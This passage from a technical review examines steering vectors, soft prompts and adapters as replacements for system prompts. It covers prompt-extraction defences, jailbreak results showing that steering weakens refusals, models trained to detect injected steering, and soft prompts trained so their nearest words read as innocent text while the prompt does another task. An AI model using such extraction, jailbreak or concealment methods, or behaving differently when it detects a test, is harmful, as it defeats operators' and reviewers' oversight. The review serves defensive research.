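| SysVec | 1.08 | 3.98 | 1.11 | 4.36 | 1.95 | 4.13 |
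| AREA | 1.57 | 6.53 | 1.40 | 7.13 | 2.06 | 6.27 |

Four other written defences, such as adding a fake prompt as bait, had leakage scores between 5.3 and 7.1. Both vector methods nearly eliminated leakage, but their quality scores were only 4.0 to 5.3, compared with about 7 for most written defences. The benchmark does not include ProxyPrompt.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to training the vectors on a finite set of examples, which can't cover everything a long prompt specifies. Suppose the shop's prompt says to mention a recall only if the manufacturer has confirmed it. If none of the example reviews mentions a recall, the training loss is the same whether or not the vectors capture this rule.

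ProxyPrompt's results support this explanation. Zhuang and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, a simulated household where a model may need more than 50 steps to complete a task such as finding an object, cooling it in a fridge and putting it in the right place. On three kinds of task, the proxies achieved between 35% and 78% of the original performance with 100 training queries, and between 78% and 100% with 400.

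Yang and colleagues also present a theorem that a soft prompt with n numbers, each with m distinguishable values, can represent at most m<sup>n</sup> different system prompts. They use this to explain why replacing a prompt takes longer to train than adding to it. But the limit is very loose. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each could store 40,960 bits even if each number had only two values, while a 1,000-token prompt with a vocabulary of 32,000 needs about 15,000 bits. The limiting factor is therefore more likely to be the training examples than the capacity of the vectors.

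The findings on SysVec's quality still conflict. Cao and colleagues found almost no loss, but Yang and colleagues measured a score of 4.36 on a closely related Llama model. Cao and colleagues' score for a model with no system prompt was 3.49. The two groups used different prompts and judges, so these scores are only roughly comparable, but the vectors in Yang and colleagues' test may have captured little of the prompts. This would also help to explain the vectors' excellent leakage scores, because an attacker can't extract prompt information that a vector doesn't contain.

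The test also put prompt obfuscation at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues trained the vectors on TruthfulQA, a general set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rather than on questions suited to each application. Pape and colleagues had used the same dataset in a case study, but an operator protecting a real product could choose more relevant queries. The drop in quality therefore partly reflects the choice of examples, though examples of every rare case would still be hard to collect.

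### Attention drift

To find out why written instructions fail to protect a prompt, Yang and colleagues measured where the model's attention goes. They combined ten system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 extraction queries, giving 200,000 cases per model. For each case they computed

DAR = A<sub>def</sub> / (A<sub>def</sub> + A<sub>adv</sub>)

where A<sub>def</sub> is the average attention that the output pays to each token of the defensive instruction, and A<sub>adv</sub> is the average for each token of the attack. If these are 0.001 and 0.004, the ratio is 0.2. Successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones, even at the first word of the response. Yang and colleagues call this shift towards the attack attention drift.

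The cause they propose is the competition for attention described earlier for soft prompts. The attack asks for the output that the model is about to write, so its tokens match the model's query slightly better, and the softmax enlarges the difference. On Mistral, 8.7% of attack tokens had a score of zero or above, compared with 5.8% of defensive tokens, and those scores averaged 0.62 and 0.52. In Yang and colleagues' approximation, which ignores negative scores, each attack token then gets

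(8.7 / 5.8) × e<sup>0.62 − 0.52</sup> ≈ 1.7

times the attention of a defensive token. The same calculation gives only about 1.2 for the two Llama models. This is a modest advantage, although averages may understate it because the softmax favours the highest scores.

These measurements show a correlation. A model may attend more to a request because it is going to comply with it, so the drift could be a sign of the failure rather than its cause.

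### Keeping the text and adding a soft prompt

AREA, short for Attention Re-Anchoring, tries to reverse the drift. It leaves the system prompt as text, follows it with a defensive instruction and then adds eight trained vectors before the user's message. The instruction includes a fixed refusal phrase for the model to use when someone asks for its prompt. Training combines three losses:

- The attention loss, −log(A<sub>def</sub> / A<sub>user</sub>), falls as the first output token attends more to the defensive instruction relative to the user's message. If the averages are 0.002 and 0.004, the loss is 0.69, and if training reverses them it is −0.69.
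- The refusal loss falls as the refusal phrase becomes more likely in response to an extraction query.
- The usability loss is the divergence between the model's answers to ordinary queries with and without the defence.

Yang and colleagues trained the vectors on 200 TruthfulQA questions and 20 extraction queries, which took about nine minutes per prompt. The TruthfulQA questions matter less here than for obfuscation, because the written prompt still contains the application's rules. AREA's leakage scores on the benchmark were slightly higher than those of the vector replacements, but its quality scores were much higher.

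Removing the refusal loss weakened the defence more than removing the attention loss did, so part of AREA's success comes from training the model to refuse. Without the refusal loss, the model still often declined extraction requests, which is some evidence that directing attention to the instruction helps, but it gave long explanations that revealed something about the prompt.

The prompt is still in the context, so a better attack can still expose it. On Llama 3.1, GCG raised AREA's leakage score from 1.40 to 2.39, compared with 8.02 without a defence. The GCG attacker had to optimise against a substitute prompt because the real one was hidden. In a further test, a language model rewrote its extraction queries over up to 500 attempts, and Yang and colleagues selected the attempts closest to the true prompt, which a real attacker could not do. Similarity in meaning between the output and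 the prompt rose to about 0.67, compared with AREA's average of 0.13 in the main test. Most of these leaks were paraphrases. Giving less weight to the usability loss restored much of the protection.

### Secrecy and authority

A secret system prompt can still be easy to guess, because users can observe how it changes the model's behaviour. *PromptKeeper* (2024) points out that even ordinary questions such as "Describe yourself" can reveal what the prompt contains. *Uncovering Prompt Elements Cloning System Prompts from Behavioral Traces* (2025) describes a method of asking harmless questions, breaking the observed behaviour into elements and rebuilding a prompt with a similar effect, without extracting the original text. A vector that faithfully reproduces the original behaviour can't prevent this, and it can't hide a string that the model has to write in its answers, such as the web address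 of an image service.

Secrecy also differs from authority, which an instruction has if the model follows it even when hostile text contradicts it. The competitor who plants a false recall in a review doesn't need to know the shop's prompt. Secrecy may make a tailored attack harder to design, but a general command to report a recall could work just as well.

None of the four studies tests whether hostile text can make an application abandon its task. Pape, Zhuang, Cao and their colleagues measured leakage and the quality of ordinary answers. Cao and colleagues say they also wanted an instruction that users cannot manipulate or overwrite. Users cannot change the SysVec vector itself, but the team ran no experiment in which a user tries to override its effect. AREA comes closest, because an extraction attack has to defeat its written instruction not to reveal the prompt. But this tests only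 one rule, which Yang and colleagues had trained the vectors specifically to enforce.

Cao and colleagues tested whether SysVec keeps its effect in long conversations. After 15 rounds, Llama 2's answers with the written prompt all received the lowest possible score, while those with the vector averaged 7.74. This fits the earlier point that long text dilutes a written prompt but not a steering vector. However, the model with the written prompt was repeating irrelevant text, so it may have run out of space in its context window rather than the prompt gradually losing its effect. The earlier turns were also harmless and did not argue against the prompt.

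Other results show that a model with a hidden prompt still readily follows written instructions. When Cao and colleagues added a line asking for answers in French, the model complied 91.0% of the time with SysVec and 92.5% with a written prompt. When Zhuang and colleagues added an instruction to name blue as the model's favourite colour, each of three models obeyed with all 20 proxies. Both groups presented this as a convenience for operators who want to add a rule without retraining. These tests were not attacks, because the added text came from the operator and didn't conflict with the hidden prompt. But they give no reason to think that a vector makes a model less responsive to text.

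Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that vectors can keep controlling a model when users tell it to ignore its instructions. Their RePS vectors did this better than written prompts. Wu and colleagues also suggest using vectors where a leaked system prompt would be a problem. But each of their vectors enforced one simple rule, while the methods in this section try to replace whole prompts.

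Replacing a whole prompt with vectors could even weaken the authority of its instructions. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the model to ignore commands inside reviews. This instruction makes little difference to summaries of clean reviews, so training vectors only to reproduce those summaries provides almost no signal for learning it. The operator could add reviews containing such commands to the training data, as Chen and colleagues did for DefensiveTokens, and use the correct summaries as targets. None of the three replacement methods used such training data.

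## How steering vectors and adapters weaken refusals

A vector or adapter can lose part of the instruction it was meant to carry, and it can also change behaviour that the operator never meant to touch. Most of the evidence for such side effects concerns refusals. A vector for tidier output, or an adapter for a narrow task, can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. The operator in these studies is honest and the attacker can only send text. (Vectors built to break refusals on purpose are a separate problem.)

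### Vectors made from harmless examples

Suppose the kettle shop adds a steering vector to get its summaries in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested a vector of this kind and another meant to stop needless refusals, both built only from harmless requests. For the JSON vector, they took 400 requests with and without an added instruction to answer in JSON, and averaged the difference in activations. For the compliance vector, they paired each of 100 requests with one opening that agreed to help and one that refused, then extracted the main direction separating the two.

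Both vectors worked as intended on three older chat models. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, and the compliance vector cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%. Xiong and colleagues then sent the models 400 harmful requests with no jailbreak. The compliance vector raised the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. An operator would have gained very little from using it, since this model refused only 2% of harmless requests without it. The JSON vector raised the ASR on Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%.

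Jailbreaks also worked better against the steered model. One attack program, CoP, combines persuasion tactics to rewrite a harmful request until the model complies. It succeeded against Llama 2 in 77% of cases without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other programs did better with steering too, but each was tested on only 50 requests. With the JSON vector, one succeeded two more times and the other three, which could be chance.

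The compliance result is easy to understand, because the vector suppresses refusals and nothing in its data distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The JSON result is more worrying, because output format has nothing to do with safety. Xiong and colleagues argue that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. When they compared the models' next-token probabilities with and without steering, the largest differences were in those first tokens. An answer that opens with a curly bracket skips the usual apology, and the model then tends to continue without refusing.

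### Refusals that hold until someone tries a jailbreak

Testing a steered model with plain harmful requests may not reveal that its refusals have weakened. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used five methods to steer four models away from needless refusals. They included harmful requests paired with refusals in the training examples so that the vectors would preserve proper refusals. They then sent each model harmful requests, both plain and with 25 known jailbreak texts in front. The table shows the percentage of safe responses, with changes across the five methods in percentage points.

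| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Change with steering | Jailbreaks, unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

Every method lowered every model's safety under jailbreaks. The smallest drop was five points, on Qwen, but the vector that caused it also cut the model's accuracy on exam questions from 62% to 33%.

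Vectors unrelated to refusal can have similar effects. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness. Without a jailbreak, the ASR usually changed by less than 15 points. With either of two simple jailbreak templates, it often rose by more than 30 points, and by as much as 57. Some vectors instead lowered the ASR, by up to 50 points. A trait's effect was hard to predict from its meaning. For example, steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made the models harder to jailbreak.

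### Overlapping directions

All three groups attribute the weakened refusals to overlap between the steering vector and the directions inside the model that separate harmful from harmless requests. Xiong and colleagues describe the model as refusing when a score w·h crosses a threshold, where h is the model's activation and w is a direction that marks harmful requests. Adding a steering vector v with strength α shifts the score by α(w·v), so the vector affects refusals whenever its dot product with w isn't zero.

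Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, w is (1, 0), and the model refuses when the score is positive. The JSON vector v is (−1.5, 2), and α is 1. The dot product w·v is 1·(−1.5) + 0·2 = −1.5, so steering lowers every score by 1.5.

| Request | h | Score, unsteered | Score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (4, 1) | 4 | 2.5 |
| Same request in a jailbreak | (1, 1) | 1 | −0.5 |

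The model refuses the plain request with or without the vector. The jailbreak makes the request look more harmless and removes most of the safety margin, but it succeeds only when the vector is added. Consistent with this, Goyal and Daumé found that jailbroken requests produced activations much closer to those of harmless requests in one layer of Qwen2.5 7B.

Li and colleagues tested the overlap more directly. They estimated a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean on harmful ones. They then measured the cosine between this direction and each steering vector (the dot product divided by both lengths, or −0.6 in the example). In five of the six models, the cosine correlated with the vector's effect on one of the jailbreaks, at −0.92 or stronger. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Judging by the reported statistics,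 they tested only about nine vectors per model.

One repair is to subtract the part of v that lies along w. In the example this leaves (0, 2), whose dot product with w is zero. When Li and colleagues did this with their estimated directions, the average effect of steering on the ASR shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. One reason may be that the estimated direction is slightly wrong. If the model's real direction were (0.8, −0.6), the original vector would lower the score by 2.4 and the repaired one would still lower it by 1.2. The model may also have more than one such direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* reports that a single direction can control safety refusals, but that several distinct directions do so about equally well, so correcting v for one of them would leave the others.

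There is also evidence against using a vector's cosine with the refusal direction as a safety check. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three models. A typical vector changed between 22 and 33 behaviours besides its target. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, and a vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusals.

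The side effects of steering are often asymmetric. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model express uncertainty more often, but steering towards expressing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results.

The two groups disagree even about Qwen2.5 7B, which both tested. But Li and colleagues measured jailbreaks, while Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline requests, where the model may be far from the threshold. Overlap may therefore matter mainly when an attack has already brought the model close to the threshold. Either way, a low cosine doesn't show that a vector is safe.

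### An adapter trained for another purpose

Adapters can weaken refusals too. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained LoRA adapters to make models report when someone had added a steering vector. Half of the 13,656 training examples were about detecting vectors, and the other half were general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, included to preserve the models' other abilities. When they sent 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5 32B without steering, the original model complied with 1% and the model with the adapter complied with 23%.

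The adapter also made the model easier to steer into compliance. With a compliance vector at its highest strength, the original model complied 19% of the time and the adapted model 55%. A program classified the answers by looking for set phrases, so some answers it counted as compliant may have been odd rather than harmful. Even so, compliance without steering rose from 1% to 23%, a large increase for an adapter unrelated to harmful requests, and the general instructions did not prevent it.

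Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always weaken refusals. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for four models on tasks such as school mathematics and science questions. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data and then declined. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, the smallest model became less safe, and the fourth became safer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama rose from 82% to 95% after harmless training with ordinary LoRA.

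The kind of harmless data may explain part of the difference. *Safety Offset Learning (2026)* describes training models to answer harmless requests that they had tended to refuse. This also made them more willing to answer harmful requests, if the training answers differed enough from the model's usual refusals and the model couldn't learn the difference from some superficial cue. Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector similarly teaches the model to refuse less using only harmless examples. School mathematics gives a model much less practice at overcoming its refusals. The kind of data doesn't obviously explain the results for the detection adapter, whose examples were not chosen to overcome refusals.

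### Models that notice steering

The detection training worked well. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested seven trained models on 121 concepts absent from the training data. They added a vector for a concept such as "violin" and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. No model reported an injected thought when there was no vector. Before training, the seven models detected 0% to 8% of the vectors. Earlier work also found that Anthropic's Claude models were unreliable at detecting injected thoughts without such training.

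The models learned to recognise particular directions rather than steering in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used other methods to build vectors for the same concepts, and Gemma 2 9B detected at least 64% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors. It detected almost none of those that pointed in other directions, even when they were the same length.

Training models to detect steering vectors didn't help them resist the vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards chosen wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave those answers more often after detection training. On Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase occurred because strong steering often turned the original models' answers into gibberish, which didn't count as the chosen wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer.

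Researchers sometimes use steering in safety tests to see how a model would behave in other circumstances, but a model that can detect the steering might behave differently during the test. Detection could also expose an operator's private instruction if the instruction is in a vector and the model can tell users what the vector is about.

### Remedies

One remedy for steering vectors is to include harmful requests in the data used to build them. Xiong and colleagues rebuilt their compliance vector from 50 harmless requests with helpful answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals. On Llama 3 8B, the ASR for plain harmful requests fell from 36% to 5%, close to the unsteered 4%. Under CoP, it fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. The model still refused slightly fewer harmless requests than without a vector. However, this was a preliminary test on one model, and Goyal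 and Daumé also included refusals of harmful requests in their data, which did not prevent the losses under jailbreaks.

Another approach constrains the vector's direction. One of Goyal and Daumé's five methods makes the vector perpendicular to an estimated direction for proper refusals. This method preserved refusals of plain harmful requests, but safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points.

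In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) got much better results by learning which direction to remove. They used gradient descent to find a direction whose removal from v restores the probability of refusal words such as "cannot" at the start of answers to harmful requests. Some of these requests were placed inside simple jailbreak templates. The repaired vector also has to keep its intended effect and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over three steered traits and seven kinds of test, one without a jailbreak.

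| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Estimated refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The repair also worked against three attacks that Li and Kasneci had not used in training, including GCG. The vectors kept at least 88% of their intended effect on average, and refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose by at most about four points. The limit on needless refusals is essential because, without it, Llama's refusal rate on these requests was 13 points higher with the repaired vector than with no steering.

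The three traits were willingness to accept correction, power-seeking and self-awareness, none of which requires the model to refuse less. A compliance vector would be a harder case because its purpose is so closely related to the side effect of fewer refusals.

Conditional steering changes when the software steers instead of changing the vector. *ALTSTEER (2026)* describes several systems that inspect the model's activations and strengthen refusal only when a request appears harmful. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety (2026)* gives a simple version, which adds

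max(0, (h − μ)·d) d

where μ is an average activation for neutral inputs and d is the refusal direction, with length 1. If a request measures 3 along d, the software adds 3d. If it measures −2, the software adds nothing, so an ordinary question about kettles gets its ordinary answer. The weakness is that the gate depends on the same kind of signal that jailbreaks blur. A jailbreak that lowers the measurement from 3 to −1 switches the protection off, and only tests with jailbreaks can show how often this happens.

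SaLoRA changes LoRA adapter training to preserve the model's internal responses to safety-related prompts. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that after harmless training, the 3-billion-parameter Llama refused 99% of the time with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA, up from 82% before training. Because ordinary LoRA also raised the refusal rate, this result doesn't show whether SaLoRA can prevent a loss like the one in the detection study.

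### What to test before release

Xiong and colleagues advise operators to attack the steered model before release, and again whenever the vector, its layer or its strength changes. Running the same attacks on the unmodified model shows which failures are new. Reversing a vector doesn't necessarily reverse its side effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, Li and Kasneci found that a steering factor of 1 raised one jailbreak's success rate by 14 points, and a factor of −1 raised it by 13.

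Goyal and Daumé propose testing a modified model's general abilities, its refusals of plain harmful requests, and its refusals of the same requests under jailbreaks. The results above show why the jailbreak tests are necessary, and some of the jailbreaks should adapt to the model's answers. Operators should also test harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything would pass the other safety tests.

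Ong and colleagues propose a method for choosing which other behaviours to check. It estimates how a vector's effect will travel through the layers, using only text from the unsteered model. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Comparing vectors by cosine similarity did nearly as well where it could be used, but that requires a working steering vector for every behaviour. Neither method is accurate enough to replace testing the steered model.

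The choice of judge can change the result. Unsteered Llama 3 8B refused 25% of one set of harmful requests according to a small classifier, but 86% according to a language model trained for the task. With the compliance vector, the refusal rate fell by 14 points on the first measure and 56 on the second. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a model trained on multiple-choice questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that an automated judge marked many of these answers as unsafe. Operators therefore need to read a sample of the answers themselves. With adapters, they also need to test the exact version they plan to release, since safety can fall and recover during training.

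The kettle shop would need a further test, because these studies measured jailbreaks by users, not commands hidden in reviews. The closest evidence is another experiment by Goyal and Daumé, who steered models to rely on a supplied text over what the models had learned in training. The steering worked, but it also made the models more susceptible to irrelevant or misleading text. A vector that keeps the shop's summaries faithful to the reviews might also make the model more easily influenced by the competitor's review.

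## Reading what a vector or adapter tells the model

Tests of a modified model reveal only the behaviours that someone thought to test. People can also read a written system prompt and notice an instruction that no test would have covered. They can't check a vector or adapter this way unless some method can translate its numbers into words.

### What people do with a readable prompt

In May 2025, an xAI employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot on X. Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Any colleague who read the prompt before release could have caught the line. If the instruction had been a steering vector, the employee could have swapped one file of numbers for another, and a reviewer would have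 seen only that the numbers had changed.

In July 2025, a software update brought old instructions back into use, and Grok began praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI's engineers experimented with removing parts of the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines, which the company then made public. One of them asked Grok to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". A reviewer might well have approved that line, so people can't always foresee an instruction's effects by reading it. After the failure, though, the engineers could remove one sentence at a time and rewrite the ones responsible. An operator can also remove one vector at a time from a soft prompt, but finding the one responsible doesn't give them a sentence to rewrite.

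xAI fixed a later problem by adding a line that told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions. Willison (2025) found the line in the company's public record of changes. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. A new vector can do this just as fast, but leaves no readable record.

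Outsiders can use old prompts too. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July 2025, changes to the prompts had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though answers on social topics still leaned left. The reporters needed only the text of the prompts and ordinary paid access to the model. To repeat the experiment with vectors, they would have needed the vector files and a host willing to insert them.

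Versions of a text prompt are also easy to compare. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) compared two prompts that Anthropic had published for its Claude chatbot, line by line. The newer one had a longer section on child safety and a new rule against giving diet figures to users who show signs of disordered eating, and it no longer included an instruction to avoid words such as "honestly". In *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, Willison (2026) arranged all the published versions so that standard programming tools can show when each line changed.

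Published system prompts can still be incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for each current model. Some chats use that version when web search is off, but others use versions that Anthropic does not publish. The published prompts also omit the descriptions of Claude's tools, which Willison got by asking Claude.

### Rules that rely on documents

Some official rules also assume that part of a model's instructions is readable. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a July executive order, limits US agencies to buying language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.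 The order tells officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the guidance that implements the order, requires every vendor to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, resources for users and a way to report problems. It lists system prompts, which it describes as "natural language instructions", only among the extra items that an agency may request. The US Department of Energy has since made the guidance part of its procurement policy (DOE, 2026).

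Suppose a vendor sells an agency a summariser that gets its priorities from a soft prompt or a steering vector. The vendor could truthfully answer that these priorities aren't in any natural language instruction. The guidance covers adapters more clearly, because it lists fine-tuning among the changes a vendor may have to disclose if it didn't develop the model itself. That list only gives examples, so an agency could also ask about vectors. But the agency could know that a vector exists without knowing what it does. The vendor could withhold the vector's numbers as sensitive technical data, and the agency couldn't interpret them anyway, so it would depend on the vendor's written description and tests.

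The same problem arises under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories commit to including the system prompt in their reports on models that pose systemic risk, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. They also have to describe the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse. A company that moved its instructions into vectors would still have to provide these descriptions, but readers could no longer compare them with the instructions in the system prompt.

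### The nearest words to a soft prompt

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the closest token in the vocabulary. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) defines the closest token as the one whose embedding has the highest dot product with the vector. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "summarise", with embedding (3, 1), and "translate", with embedding (1, 3). The vector (2.5, 1) has dot products of 8.5 and 5.5 with them, so it becomes "summarise". The vector (9, 8) has dot products of 35 and 33, so it also becomes "summarise", even though it is far from the first vector and may affect the model quite differently.

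Khashabi and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead by training soft prompts to do one task while their nearest tokens spelled out an unrelated text. They minimised

L(t) = task loss + γ‖t − e‖² / n

where t is the soft prompt, e holds the embeddings of the chosen text, n is the number of tokens and γ was 0.01. The second term keeps each vector close to the word it should appear to be, and the first moves it within that neighbourhood to wherever it works best.

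The experiments used 62 texts, about half of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences, with five classification tasks and the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest tokens overlapped with the chosen text by 98%. On four of the five tasks, the relative loss of accuracy was at most about 2% and the overlap was at least 94%. On the fifth, sorting questions by the type of answer they need, the relative loss was 2.3% and the overlap was 86%. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. With only four vectors, the overlap stayed below 60%.

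A dishonest supplier could therefore deliver a soft prompt that appears to read "summarise the reviews fairly" but makes the model do something else. Khashabi and colleagues warn about such attacks. They trained their prompts to have misleading translations, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary soft prompts have them. Pape and colleagues found that the tokens nearest to ordinary soft prompts are usually irrelevant.

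### Asking the model for a description

A model can use a soft prompt, so its internal states must carry some information about the task. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, tried to get the model to put this information into words. Their method, InSPEcT, works in three steps:

- Run the model on the soft prompt and save the activations at one layer.
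- Give the same model a text that lists a few tasks with their possible answers and ends in a row of placeholder tokens.
- At a chosen layer, replace the placeholders' activations with the saved ones and let the model continue the list.

This often worked on two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For example, the model described a soft prompt for classifying film reviews as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions tended to be better for soft prompts that performed their task more accurately, and longer prompts were easier to describe.

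Ramati and colleagues also looked for unintended habits. They trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI happen to go with particular answers, so a model can guess without reasoning. The researchers changed the text in the second step to ask which features the task uses. As training went on, the misleading words appeared more often in the descriptions, but other common words did not.

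When a description contained one of these words, the model usually relied on that word too. If 65% of the sentences with the word "outside" really follow from the other sentence but the model says that 70% do, its bias for that word is five percentage points. On average, this bias was positive for words in the description and about zero for the others. This is a correlation across many versions of only ten soft prompts, but it is the best evidence here that a description can reveal how a vector works, in addition to its task.

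InSPEcT depends heavily on which two layers it uses. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 possible pairs, and most of them produce nonsense.

### A trained translator

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) avoided the search for layers by training a model to translate soft prompts into text. They generated 5,500 small datasets, each with five related labels, and trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset. They then trained a copy of the same model, with a LoRA adapter, to write out the labels when given the vectors. They trained a second translator on a more varied set of 539 tasks with written instructions, this time to produce the instruction.

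The first translator found an average of 80% of the true labels on label sets kept out of training, while InSPEcT found none. The score of 0 may exaggerate the difference, because Kongsomjit and colleagues tuned InSPEcT's layers on only part of the data. A full search would have taken about 95 days. InSPEcT found all the labels for three of the five datasets that Ramati and colleagues had used, while the translator found all the labels for four and 83% of them for the fifth.

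The table compares three soft prompts with their translations. The first translation is verbatim, and the others are shortened paraphrases.

| Actual task | Translation |
|---|---|
| Sort sentences by instrument: drum, piano, violin, flute or guitar | "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo" |
| Decide whether one sentence is a plausible result of another, joined by "because" | Decide whether an explanation for a plot hole is plausible |
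| Rate a film review from terrible to great | Decide whether a message is an invitation, a call to retweet or information |

In the first row, the translator found all five labels, for a recall of 1.0, but added three wrong ones, which recall doesn't penalise. Counting them lowers the score to 0.77. The second translation has the right kind of answer, but the plot hole is made up. The third is fluent and specific but wrong. The labels-only translator had found all five ratings for the same film review task, so comparing two independent translations can expose an error when they disagree, though both can also make the same mistake.

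Kongsomjit and colleagues tested whether the descriptions were informative by using them as ordinary written prompts. The descriptions scored 0.22 for overlap with the correct answers, about 32% of the soft prompts' 0.7. The true task instructions also scored only about 0.2, so most of the gap seems to come from using a written prompt instead of a trained one, and even a perfect description of the task might not score much higher. About 84% of the descriptions did at least as well as a generic prompt that gave no information about the task.

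For each task, Kongsomjit and colleagues generated ten descriptions, chose the one that worked best on the training examples, and tested it. A developer can do this, but an agency inspecting a vendor's soft prompt may not have the training examples. The translator also works only for soft prompts made for its own base model.

A more serious limitation is that the translator was trained to reproduce a description of the task, which is the same however the soft prompt performs it. Suppose the kettle shop had two soft prompts for summarising reviews, one fair and one that plays down faults in a favoured brand. If the training data paired both kinds with "summarise the product reviews", the translator would learn to ignore the difference. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes the task but not how the soft prompt solves it. They suggest building training tasks from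 known smaller steps, so that a translator could learn to name them.

### Training prompts to be readable

Instead of translating a finished soft prompt, developers could train it to be readable from the start. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, tried this by rewarding low perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The most informative results come from RLPrompt, which searches for prompts made of real tokens. With five-token prompts for classifying film reviews, accuracy fell as the reward for low perplexity grew:

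| What training rewarded | Accuracy | Resulting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" |
| Accuracy and some readability | 71% | "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" |
| Readability only | 50% | "Site Style Set Style :" |

The experiment only weakly supports Patel and colleagues' claim that this trade-off is fundamental. The models were small, and the prompts were ordinary text, not soft vectors. Their attempt to force soft prompts onto real tokens failed to learn the task, so they never added the readability reward to it. Low perplexity is also a poor measure of meaning. One 15-token prompt was "Options" followed by 14 copies of "Info", which is easy to predict but meaningless.

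Khashabi and colleagues got readable text with a performance loss of about 2% because they let the vectors differ slightly from the words and didn't require the text to be true. The prompts that Patel and colleagues found consist of actual tokens, so they can be read exactly, but a reader learns nothing about film reviews from them. A useful method would have to produce text that is both meaningful and accurate, and neither experiment did.

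### What an adapter reveals about itself

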